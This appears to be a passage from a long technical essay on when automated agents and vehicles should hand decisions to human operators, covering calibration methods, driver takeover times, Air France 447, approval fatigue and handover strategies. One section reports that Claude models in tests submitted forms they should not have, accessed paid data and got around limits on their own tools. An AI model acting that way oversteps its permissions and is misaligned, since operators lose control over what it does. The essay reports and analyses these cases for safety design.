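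For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time starts with 3 to 2 odds of success. A signal that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones halves those odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27%.

After each step, the agent compares handing over now with continuing for at least one more step. Continuing uses some computing time, but the next signal may settle the question. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that ignored the value of further evidence handed over 68% of questions, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. The full rule, which included that value, handed over 40%, and 96.0% of the final answers were right. At the last step no more evidence can arrive, so the threshold for handing over is the same as in the earlier formula for a fallible human.

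Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on the running estimate, though the threshold may change from step to step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of one another among attempts that will succeed, and also among those that will fail. Real text violates this assumption because neighbouring words carry much the same evidence, so the method counts that evidence more than once and its estimates become overconfident.

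Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 Python tasks. A small Qwen model could pass its work to a larger one. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. The pair solved about 75%, while generating 30% less text than a method that waited for the small model to finish before deciding. But the running estimate was little better than chance at the start of an answer. Even at the end, it ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one only about 76% of the time. The estimate improves as the answer progresses, but an agent that waits for better evidence leaves less time for whoever takes over.

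*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to individual actions. A smaller model proposes the next action, and software calculates the model's uncertainty from its word probabilities. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model decides that step. In simulated household tasks, handing over about 15% of the steps was enough to match the larger model working alone. Uncertainty about the action was a better guide than uncertainty in the reasoning that led to it.

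ReDAct has no formal guarantee. The researchers chose the threshold so that the larger model would receive about five calls per task in trial runs, which limits the expense but does not limit the number of errors. The trial runs did not include the larger model, whose decisions change what happens next, so the actual number of calls differed slightly from the plan. In the household tasks, most requests came late, because the smaller model's uncertainty rose as a failing attempt went on. A human who took over at that point would often face a problem that the agent had already made worse.

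Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, added a guarantee to this approach. They try many thresholds on calibration tasks and accept only those that pass statistical tests. With 90% confidence, an accepted threshold keeps the average success rate above a chosen minimum and the share of handovers below a chosen maximum. The guarantee again requires that the calibration tasks come from the same mix as the real ones.

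If no threshold passes, Farzaneh and Simeone's agent never hands over. That saves money on the larger model, but a critical system should stop or ask for help instead. They also found that long reasoning can make an agent more and more confident in a poor action, until it no longer triggers a handover. To prevent this, they end the reasoning once the agent has settled on an action and measure its uncertainty then.

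Shaikh's method, ReDAct and the method of Farzaneh and Simeone all hand over to a stronger model rather than a human. Unlike a person, a model can take five calls per task all day without tiring and read a task's whole history almost at once. The stronger model may also fail on the same tasks as the weaker one. In Shaikh's study, the larger model failed 43 of the 97 Python tasks that the small model failed. These studies are decent evidence that an agent can detect some of its own trouble as it works, but poor evidence for how often it should call a person.

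### Knowing that one should ask, and asking

An accurate estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found little connection between models' estimates of their own accuracy and how readily they handed over decisions. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but still handed over most of its decisions. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy on most types of case but still tended to act rather than hand over. Assessors therefore have to measure the accuracy of an agent's self-estimates separately from its readiness to hand over.

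Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models, during tests and internal use, submitted forms they should not have, accessed data that required a fee, and got around limits on their own tools. The cases involved real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic was reporting cases that had gone wrong, so they do not show how often Claude stops and asks when it is blocked.

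Better calibration would probably not have prevented most of these actions. An agent can notice that a website has refused it access without knowing how likely it is to be right. It might even have been right that its way around the restriction would work, but it lacked permission, which only a human could give.

One case was different. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. The model seems to have misjudged when it had reached the stopping point.

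Training can encourage agents to keep going rather than stop and ask, for example by rewarding them only for finished tasks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. The company has also built software that detects and blocks such actions, and in Anthropic's own tests the software stopped all the reported cases.

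Blocking an action does not bring in a human, and a persistent agent may try another way to do the same thing. The software should also pause the task and send the operator a request that includes what the agent was trying to do and what stopped it. A refused login or a missing permission can trigger that request however confident the agent is.

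## Estimating whether the operator can take over in time

A request for help is useful only if the operator can act on it before time runs out. A designer therefore has to measure how long the operator takes to respond, how long they take to understand the situation, and how good the resulting decision or control is. An operator can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the remote operator in the Austin school-bus incident responded but misjudged what the bus was doing, even in clear daylight.

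These measurements affect the escalation threshold through q, the probability that the human is right. If a late answer does as much harm as a wrong one, q is the chance that the operator answers in time multiplied by the chance that a timely answer is right. An operator who answers in time in 90% of cases and is right in 95% of those has a q of 85.5%. With a penalty of 400 for an error and 100 for a handover, accounting for late answers lowers the threshold from 70% to 60.5%, so the agent should keep more decisions for itself.

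A faster answer may be less accurate. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time after looking at a scene for 5 seconds and 90% of the time after 20 seconds. If a mistake does 400 units of harm, the extra 15 seconds reduce the expected harm from mistakes from 160 units to 40. Waiting is worthwhile if each second of delay does less than 8 units of harm, which is likely for a car parked on a quiet street and less likely for one blocking an ambulance.

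### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and then ask the driver to take the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time between a request, or a critical event on the road, and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Across the studies, 520 average takeover times for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

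Zhang and colleagues compared these figures between pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined both approaches. The table gives results from the paired comparisons, which are the best evidence of cause and effect.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
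| Driver holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Driver doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 seconds |

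The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

Drivers took longer to take control when they had more time, so takeover time is partly their choice. With time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. In one experiment, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. In another, people who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds therefore does not measure how fast people can respond, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers against simply trying to reduce it. They prefer giving drivers more time, for instance with sensors that detect trouble further ahead.

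### Why slow responses matter more than the average

A designer who compares only average takeover times can choose the more dangerous option. Suppose one operator always takes over in 4 seconds. Another takes 2 seconds in 95 cases out of 100 and 20 seconds in the other five, for an average of 2.9 seconds. If a car needs a human to take over within 7 seconds, the second operator is too late in five cases out of 100, despite having the lower average.

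Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that collision risk depends on these outliers, which their data cannot measure. Conditions with a longer average response time tended to have a wider spread, so a long average suggests that very slow responses are more likely too. But a driver who has fallen asleep might take longer to respond than 99.999% of drivers, and researchers cannot expect to see a one-in-100,000 event among 4,556 people.

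The reported averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. If 95 of 100 drivers take over in an average of 3 seconds and the other five do nothing, the published figure is 3 seconds. The share of all drivers who take over within the time available is a more useful measure, because it counts those who never respond as failures. The international rule for automated lane keeping, for example, gives drivers ten seconds.

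Earlier reviewers had suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over, and that 10 seconds is probably enough. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure.

### Control after the takeover

Touching the brake counts as a takeover in these studies, however badly the driver then brakes. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the quality of control, but they cite several experiments in which drivers under pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign, because people respond fastest when they are already in trouble. An earlier review found that drivers with more time took over later and controlled the car better.

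Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to react than they would be on the road. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. A driver who has to take over only once a year gets little of this practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest trusting the direction of the effects more than the exact number of seconds.

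### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 responded to a handover almost immediately but never understood what had happened to their aircraft. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, reconstructed the rest of the flight from its recorders in its *Final Report* (2012).

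Shortly after 2.10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up, reaching 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft began a climb it could not sustain at that altitude.

The flight computers had also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The other copilot read out the change, but BEA suggests that the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant, and may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall.

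A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time before it, and the stall warning had gone off briefly twice at the start, which may have led them to distrust it. The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. A guidance display had also reappeared and was directing him to raise the nose. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots should turn that display off, but the crew never connected the procedure with their situation. The screen that lists faults had not shown them a procedure to follow.

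The speed readings agreed again after about a minute. By then the aircraft was close to the top of its climb and losing speed, and the pilot was still pulling the nose up.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he did not recognise the stall either. BEA explains that he had missed the sequence of events and needed to question the copilots about it, but the situation was too urgent. The stall warning had also stopped at about the time he came in, because the speed readings became invalid. When the pilot flying later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

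BEA lists several causes, including poor coordination between the copilots, so the abrupt handover alone does not explain the accident. But any operator who joins an emergency late is in much the same position as the captain. Besides listing current faults, the agent should tell that operator what changed and when, what it has stopped doing, and which of its readings may be wrong.

### How automation erodes the skill it relies on

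The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator watches a machine that usually works and takes over when it fails. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than the ordinary job required.

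Automation also removes the practice that maintains this skill. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only monitors a machine may gradually become an inexperienced one. Such operators lose their feel for when and how strongly to correct the machine, and they are slower to recall knowledge they rarely use. They also lack the up-to-date picture of the process that people build up by controlling it by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

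BEA notes that, after initial training, a pilot is unlikely to encounter an approaching stall more than a few times in a career. Yet the safety model for airliners relied on pilots to recognise the signs and remember what to do.

However, a crew can also lack a skill because nobody taught it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. BEA's records show that both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous year or so, but it evidently did not prepare them for this case. The accident is therefore weaker evidence that skills fade than people often think, but it is strong evidence that designers cannot take an operator's skills for granted.

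Bainbridge suggested letting operators regularly control the process by hand, or practise on a simulator where manual control is impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

Remote staff at a robotaxi company answer requests from a whole fleet, so they keep their everyday skills fresher than a driver who takes over once a year. They still have little real experience of their rarest tasks. Waymo retrains its operators every six months and has them practise on recordings of real events, but the first operator to use its tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road in a real emergency will have only training to rely on.

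### Advising a car and steering it

A remote operator knows less about a car's surroundings than a driver inside it does. The operator sees through cameras, cannot feel the car move, and receives everything slightly late. These limitations matter much more when the operator steers the car than when the operator only advises it.

Waymo's operators only advise, and they do not watch any car continuously. Each request goes to an available operator certified for that kind of question. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the average time between request and advice is "a matter of seconds", including the time the operator takes to study the scene. Latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and operator, makes up little of this. Its median is about 150 milliseconds each way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad.

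An adviser needs enough context to answer a single question. Zoox, another robotaxi company, lets its staff see and hear what the car does and shows them what the car plans to do next. Time pressure can still make their answers worse. Waymo judges its operators by correctness and handling time, and a strict time target could encourage them to answer before they understand the situation.

An operator who steers the car needs a continuous, current view, and latency matters in both directions. If latency is 250 milliseconds each way, the operator's response takes effect at least half a second after an event in front of the car, even if the operator reacts instantly. In that time, a car travels a little over 2 metres at 10 mph and more than 14 metres at 65 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving. Tesla also says in its letter that its software checks the connection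 and the car's condition before it accepts direct control, and limits how hard the operator can accelerate. The company does not give a latency figure.

At the other companies, signals typically took between about 100 milliseconds (May Mobility) and 300 milliseconds (Motional) to travel from car to operator, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and it treats the variation among companies as a serious risk. However, that research concerns steering, and most of these companies' staff only give advice. The senator's office acknowledges that neither researchers nor regulators have established a limit on delay for advice.

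The senator's office also asks whether latency gave the operator in the school-bus incident an outdated picture. That seems unlikely. According to the NTSB, the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference. The operator may have misread the scene. Several other vehicles had driven past the bus while the Waymo car waited, one of them just before the operator answered, which could have made the bus look inactive. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a cause.

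Tesla crash reports give some recent evidence of how well remote control works on real roads. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from the company's filings with the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, injuring nobody.

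By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, had counted five such crashes. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 described a crash under remote driving, which is unsurprising because neither company's staff drive the cars remotely.

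Every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Without a published count of those, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate. The crashes show that a low speed limit mainly reduces the damage and does not help the operator see an obstacle that the cameras miss.

Advice is the safer option when the car could drive on by itself if somebody answered its question, but it is less useful when the car cannot find a way forward at all. Tesla also has an intermediate option, a command that moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. The operator has far less to control than with full steering, and a designer should try something like it first.

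### Approval requests that people stop reading

Software agents often hand over less control than a robotaxi does. A coding assistant, for example, may plan a command and ask its user to approve it before it runs. When people answer such requests very quickly, it is often because they have stopped reading them. A designer who measured only response time would rate a user who clicked "approve" within half a second as an ideal operator, even if the user hadn't read the request.

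The strain of repeated requests, which Mirsky and colleagues warn about, can lead a user to approve everything. The result is then the same as if the agent had acted alone, so the human's chance of being right, q, equals the agent's, p, and a handover can never be worthwhile. It may also do harm, because the record will show that a human approved an action nobody checked.

The number of requests therefore affects how well the user answers them. Suppose an agent plans 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and requests approval for each. A user who reads a request carefully spots a harmful action 90% of the time. If they read all 1,000 carefully, they would catch 18 harmful actions. If they got tired and read only one in ten, they would catch about two.

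Now suppose the agent asks only about the 100 riskiest actions, which include 15 of the harmful ones. A user who reads all 100 carefully will catch 13 or 14. Five harmful actions go ahead without the agent asking, but the user still stops far more than before. Having an agent ask more often as a precaution can therefore make it less safe.

Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings had often doubted the stall warning too. Similarly, a user who has seen 99 harmless requests in a row has little reason to study the next one.

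One remedy is to replace many small approvals with limits that the user sets once and the software must enforce. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting people restrict an agent's tools, resources and range of tasks without specifying every action. A coding assistant could then edit files freely in one folder and ask before touching anything outside it.

In the remaining requests, the agent should give the user what they need to decide. Many users understand little from a line of code, so the agent should state what will happen and whether it can be undone, as in "Delete 1,240 files from the shared folder, with no backup." It should also explain why it wants to delete the files, because a user who understands the command may still not know whether it serves the task.

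## Planning for an operator who does not answer

An operator may not answer even a clear request. They may be busy with another car, asleep or out of signal, and the agent often cannot tell which. If it asked by email, it may not know whether the operator has seen the question.

Scerri and colleagues objected to having an agent choose once between acting and asking, because it must either risk waiting too long or give up the operator's better judgment. A time limit on the wait helps, but when it runs out the decision returns to an agent that was unsure enough to ask. In their office trial, a fixed five-minute limit still led to serious mistakes.

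### Planned sequences of control

Scerri and colleagues instead proposed planned sequences called transfer-of-control strategies. Each one sets out who holds a decision, for how long, and what happens if nobody answers. In their notation, H is the human, A is the agent, and a number in brackets is a time limit. H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. The sequence ends as soon as someone decides. The shortest strategies are H, in which the agent hands the decision over for good, and A, in which it acts alone.

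The letter D stands for a coordination change, an action such as postponing or reordering a joint task that allows more time for a decision but has a downside. Under H(5)DH(5)A, the agent asks the human, postpones the task after five minutes of silence, gives the human five more minutes, and then decides itself. A strategy can also start with the agent. Under ADAH, the agent first tries to decide. If it is too busy with more urgent work, it tells its teammates to expect a delay, tries again, and finally asks the human.

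The agent has to plan the whole sequence because the value of each step depends on the steps after it. Postponing a task is a waste if the agent will decide alone a moment later with no new information. Several short postponements can also annoy teammates more than one long one. With three possible decision-makers and four transfers, the agent has 81 sequences to choose from, even before it considers time limits or coordination changes.

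### What a strategy is worth

Scerri and colleagues compared strategies using a model with four elements. Decision quality, Q, is the expected value of a decision made by a given agent or human, before subtracting any loss from delay. It falls if mistakes become more likely or more harmful, and it may rise as the decision-maker gets more time or information. The response probability, P(t), describes how likely an answer is at each moment. The wait cost, W(t), is the loss that has built up if the decision is still unmade at time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. The fourth element is the coordination change, which causes a loss of its own but gains a certain amount of time.

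A decision made at time t is worth Q(t) − W(t). The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this over all the times at which an answer might come:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

For a strategy with several steps, the agent calculates each step separately and adds the results. Under H(T)A, the human has until time T, so

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt, from 0 to T, plus S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)],

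where S(T) is the probability that the human has not answered by time T. This assumes that the agent can decide instantly when its turn comes.

A coordination change at time s effectively sets the clock back by v, the time it buys. The team has already lost W(s) and does not get that back. From then until a later time t, losses build up as they would have between s − v and t − v, which adds W(t − v) − W(s − v). The total cost of delay is therefore

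W(s) + W(t − v) − W(s − v) + the price of D.

(The signs in the paper's printed equations vary, but its explanation leads to this sum.)

Postponing the task saves the most when losses accelerate. Suppose waiting t minutes for the operator causes a total loss of t²/5, which is 20 at minute 10 and 45 at minute 15. At minute 10, the agent postpones the task by ten minutes. This adds a loss of 5, but losses then grow as slowly as they did at the start, so the next five minutes add 5 instead of 25. If the operator decides at minute 15, the total loss is 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 instead of 45.

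### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a repair crew should cross a bridge that may be damaged. An engineer's decision would be worth 100 and the agent's would be worth 40. Each minute of waiting lowers the value by 2. If nobody has decided by minute 10, the crew misses a supply convoy, which lowers it by another 200.

The engineer takes five minutes to answer on average. The response times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an answer in the next minute stays at about 18%, however long the agent has waited.

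- **A:** The agent decides at once, which is worth 40.
- **H:** The engineer's decision is worth 100, less 10 for an average wait of five minutes. There is also a 13.5% chance of missing the convoy, an expected loss of 27. The total is about 63.
- **H(10)A:** The engineer answers in time in 86.5% of cases, after 3.4 minutes on average, so these decisions are worth about 93 each. Otherwise the agent decides just before minute 10, which is worth 40 − 20 = 20. The weighted average is about 83.
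- **H(10)DH(10)A:** Just before minute 10, the agent pays 5 to have the convoy wait ten minutes. The crew is then back in its starting position, which was worth 83, but has lost 20 by waiting and 5 for the postponement. That leaves 58, compared with 20 if the agent decided alone. Since the agent needs the postponement only 13.5% of the time, the value of the whole strategy rises by about 5, to 88.

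The best strategy depends heavily on how quickly the engineer answers. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Engineer's mean response time | A | H | H(10)A | H(10)DH(10)A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 40 | 63 | 83 | 88 |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 6 | 65 | 73 |
| 20 minutes | 40 | −61 | 48 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 40 | −189 | 31 | 19 |

If the engineer takes an hour on average to respond, the agent should act at once. Each minute of waiting then has about a one-in-sixty chance of producing a decision worth 60 more than the agent's own, so the expected gain is 1, against a loss of 2 from the delay. The gain and loss are equal when the mean response time is 30 minutes. An agent that always used H(10)A would therefore do well when the engineer is at a desk but badly when the engineer is in the field.

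The time a person has already been silent usually helps predict how much longer a reply will take. The exponential distribution is convenient but doesn't capture this. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to be at a desk, answering in two minutes on average, or away, answering in an hour on average. After seven minutes of silence, the chance that the engineer is at the desk has fallen to about 3%. Waiting another minute would then be expected to do more harm than good, so the agent should decide, even though it could wait three more minutes without missing the convoy. An acknowledgement such as "I'm looking at it" would make it worth waiting longer.

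### When to take control back and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues proved three general results, or lemmas, about which strategies are worth considering.

According to the first lemma, an agent should plan to take a decision back if, at some moment, it expects to lose more by waiting further than the human's decision would gain over its own. Just before minute 10 in the bridge example, the expected further loss from waiting for the engineer is about 210, including the missed convoy. The engineer's decision is worth only 60 more than the agent's, so the agent should step in.

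An agent should therefore sometimes wait indefinitely. If losses build up at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same, the agent faces the same choice at minute 50 as at minute 1, so if it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting. Without the convoy, H would be worth 90 and H(10)A only 83, so a time limit would make the outcome worse. A time limit needs a reason, such as accelerating losses or a growing suspicion that nobody is there.

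By the second lemma, a coordination change is worth including only if it is expected to reduce wait costs by more than the change itself costs. Such a change helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low. In the table, postponement adds almost nothing when the engineer takes two minutes on average to answer, because the agent rarely needs it. It adds about 7 when the average is ten minutes. When the average is an hour, it subtracts 12, because the engineer will probably still not have answered when the extra time runs out.

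There is also no number of coordination changes that is best in every situation. The third lemma shows that any number can be the best for some combination of losses from waiting, response times and decision qualities. One reason is that each further change often does more harm than the last. With the five-minute engineer, each postponement returns the crew to a position worth 83, compared with 40 for deciding immediately, so it is worth up to 43. If the convoy's first delay loses 5, the second 25 and the third 45, the agent should be prepared to ask for two delays. Another reason is that postponing a task slows an accelerating loss, so the next postponement prevents less of it.

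To see how often longer strategies are worthwhile, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. One member of each team could always answer instantly but made the worst decisions. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases and usually had fewer than eight actions. When losses built up very slowly, it was generally best to hand the decision to the most capable member and wait. When they built up quickly, it was best to give that member a brief chance to decide before the agent took the decision back. Longer strategies were most useful when losses built up at a moderate rate. These results come from the model itself, so they don't measure how well the strategies work in practice.

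An earlier experiment by Goodrich and colleagues provides some outside support for Scerri and colleagues' model. It tested four ways of controlling robots, from steering them directly to leaving them alone, while varying how long the user neglected them. Neglect reduced performance less when the robots had more autonomy. The model produced curves of the same general shape, but Scerri and colleagues fitted it to the experiment already knowing the results, and they compared only the shapes.

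An agent also has to revise its plan when circumstances change, for instance when the engineer leaves the desk. Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process for this, a standard method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. It computes in advance the best action for each combination of who controls the decision, how much time has passed and whether anyone has answered, so the agent can look up its next step. One option is to wait before asking anyone, which makes sense if a better-informed decision will soon be possible and the delay does little harm.

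### Ten seconds on the motorway

In many countries, the law requires cars that drive themselves on motorways to follow a sequence of this kind. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. The original rules took effect in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) and limited such systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

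When the system needs the driver, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving. The regulation sets out what must follow.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Show a visual warning, add sound or vibration, and stop any film or game on its built-in screens |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger and include a physical signal such as vibration |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
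| During the manoeuvre | Slow to a standstill with hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Stay put until somebody moves the car manually |

In the notation above, this is roughly H(10 seconds)F, where F is the fallback the system uses when no human answers in time. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. The car keeps driving while it waits, so ten seconds without an answer need not do much harm. It may also slow down during the request, which allows more time, as a coordination change does.

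The ten-second minimum applies in ordinary cases. The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately if it or its driving system fails severely. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

When the car will need the driver at a predictable point, such as a motorway exit, it must request the handover early enough to be able to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must make the request at least half a kilometre ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough. Designers of other agents can time requests the same way, by working backwards from the last moment at which the fallback is still possible.

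The regulation also requires the car to keep checking whether the driver could respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also does so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. These checks give some indication of how likely the driver is to respond before a response is needed. Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road.

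The ten-second rule appears not to have changed since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the first four supplements to the current version and mentions no change to the rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a fifth supplement, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt lane-keeping systems that regulators have already approved under a broader regulation on automated driving.

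The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted that broader regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, instead of passing fixed tests. They will also need safe fallback strategies.

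In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a more explicit fallback rule, under which a car must abandon a handover and begin its fallback if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a British paper that raises the possibility of rules for a vehicle that expects remote support and does not get it. Such rules would matter more to robotaxi companies than the ten-second rule does, because these companies rely on remote staff every day.

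### Keeping somebody capable in control

Scerri and colleagues mainly considered decisions that can be delayed for a while, though the delay does some harm. Driving is different because a moving car must be under someone's control at every moment. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) presents a model in which exactly one party, either the human or the agent, is in control at any time. The model also specifies which parties can act in each situation. In the paper's example, the car can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, while the human can drive on all of them.

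The system is in a "live" state if whoever is in control can act there. A self-driving car is in a live state on a well-mapped road, but not on an unmapped road with nobody at the wheel. Wray and colleagues call a plan strong if it guarantees that the system stays in a live state, and weak otherwise. Their model also allows a transfer to fail. Asking the driver to take over does not change who is in control, so the car remains responsible until the driver has taken over.

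A car can therefore plan its route around the chance that the driver will not respond. Suppose a short route takes 20 minutes but requires the driver to take over on the way. If the driver does not respond, the car pulls over and loses 30 minutes. A longer route takes 24 minutes, and the car can drive all of it alone. If the driver misses one request in ten, the short route takes 23 minutes on average and is the better choice. If the driver misses one in five, it takes 26 minutes on average, and the car should choose the longer route.

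A separate part of the model handles the request to the driver. It uses the time remaining and imperfect sensor readings of the driver to choose when to send another message, how insistent to make it and when to give up. It also accounts for the annoyance that too many messages would cause.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the human driver is always capable and that the system can always abandon a transfer safely. The first is untrue of a driver who has just woken up, so a designer would have to make capability depend on the driver's condition as well as the road. For a car, abandoning a transfer safely means pulling over to the side of the road.

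The requirement that exactly one party be in control is also hard to apply to steering. Under another of the October proposals to the UN, the car would gradually reduce its control as the driver took over, and increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. For a second or two, both would affect the car's movement. This could prevent a sudden swerve, but the designer still has to specify who is responsible until the transfer is complete. The agent is the safest choice, because it can detect that it has not yet given up control.

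### When stopping is not safe

A stopped vehicle may still be in danger or in the way, although engineers often treat stopping as the end of the problem. Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the car to aim for the stopping place with the least risk, which may be the hard shoulder. If the car cannot reach a better place, it may stop in its own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, since a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard.

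Stopping gives an operator time to answer. It usually slows the rate at which losses build up, but how much depends on where the vehicle stops. Suppose a car waiting on a hard shoulder loses 1 unit a minute and a car blocking a junction loses 20. If a remote operator takes five minutes to answer on average, the expected losses are 5 and 100. Now suppose the car in the junction could creep to the far side first, with a 2% chance of a collision that would add a loss of 2,000. The expected loss would be 40 from the possible collision plus 5 from waiting at the roadside, or 45 in total. Moving on would be better than stopping at once, even though the route is uncertain.

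A car on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance also needs a fallback that moves it out of the way before it stops. A fallback that is safe for one car may not be safe when a hundred use it at once. The power cut in San Francisco made many cars request help just as it made junctions dangerous places to wait. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

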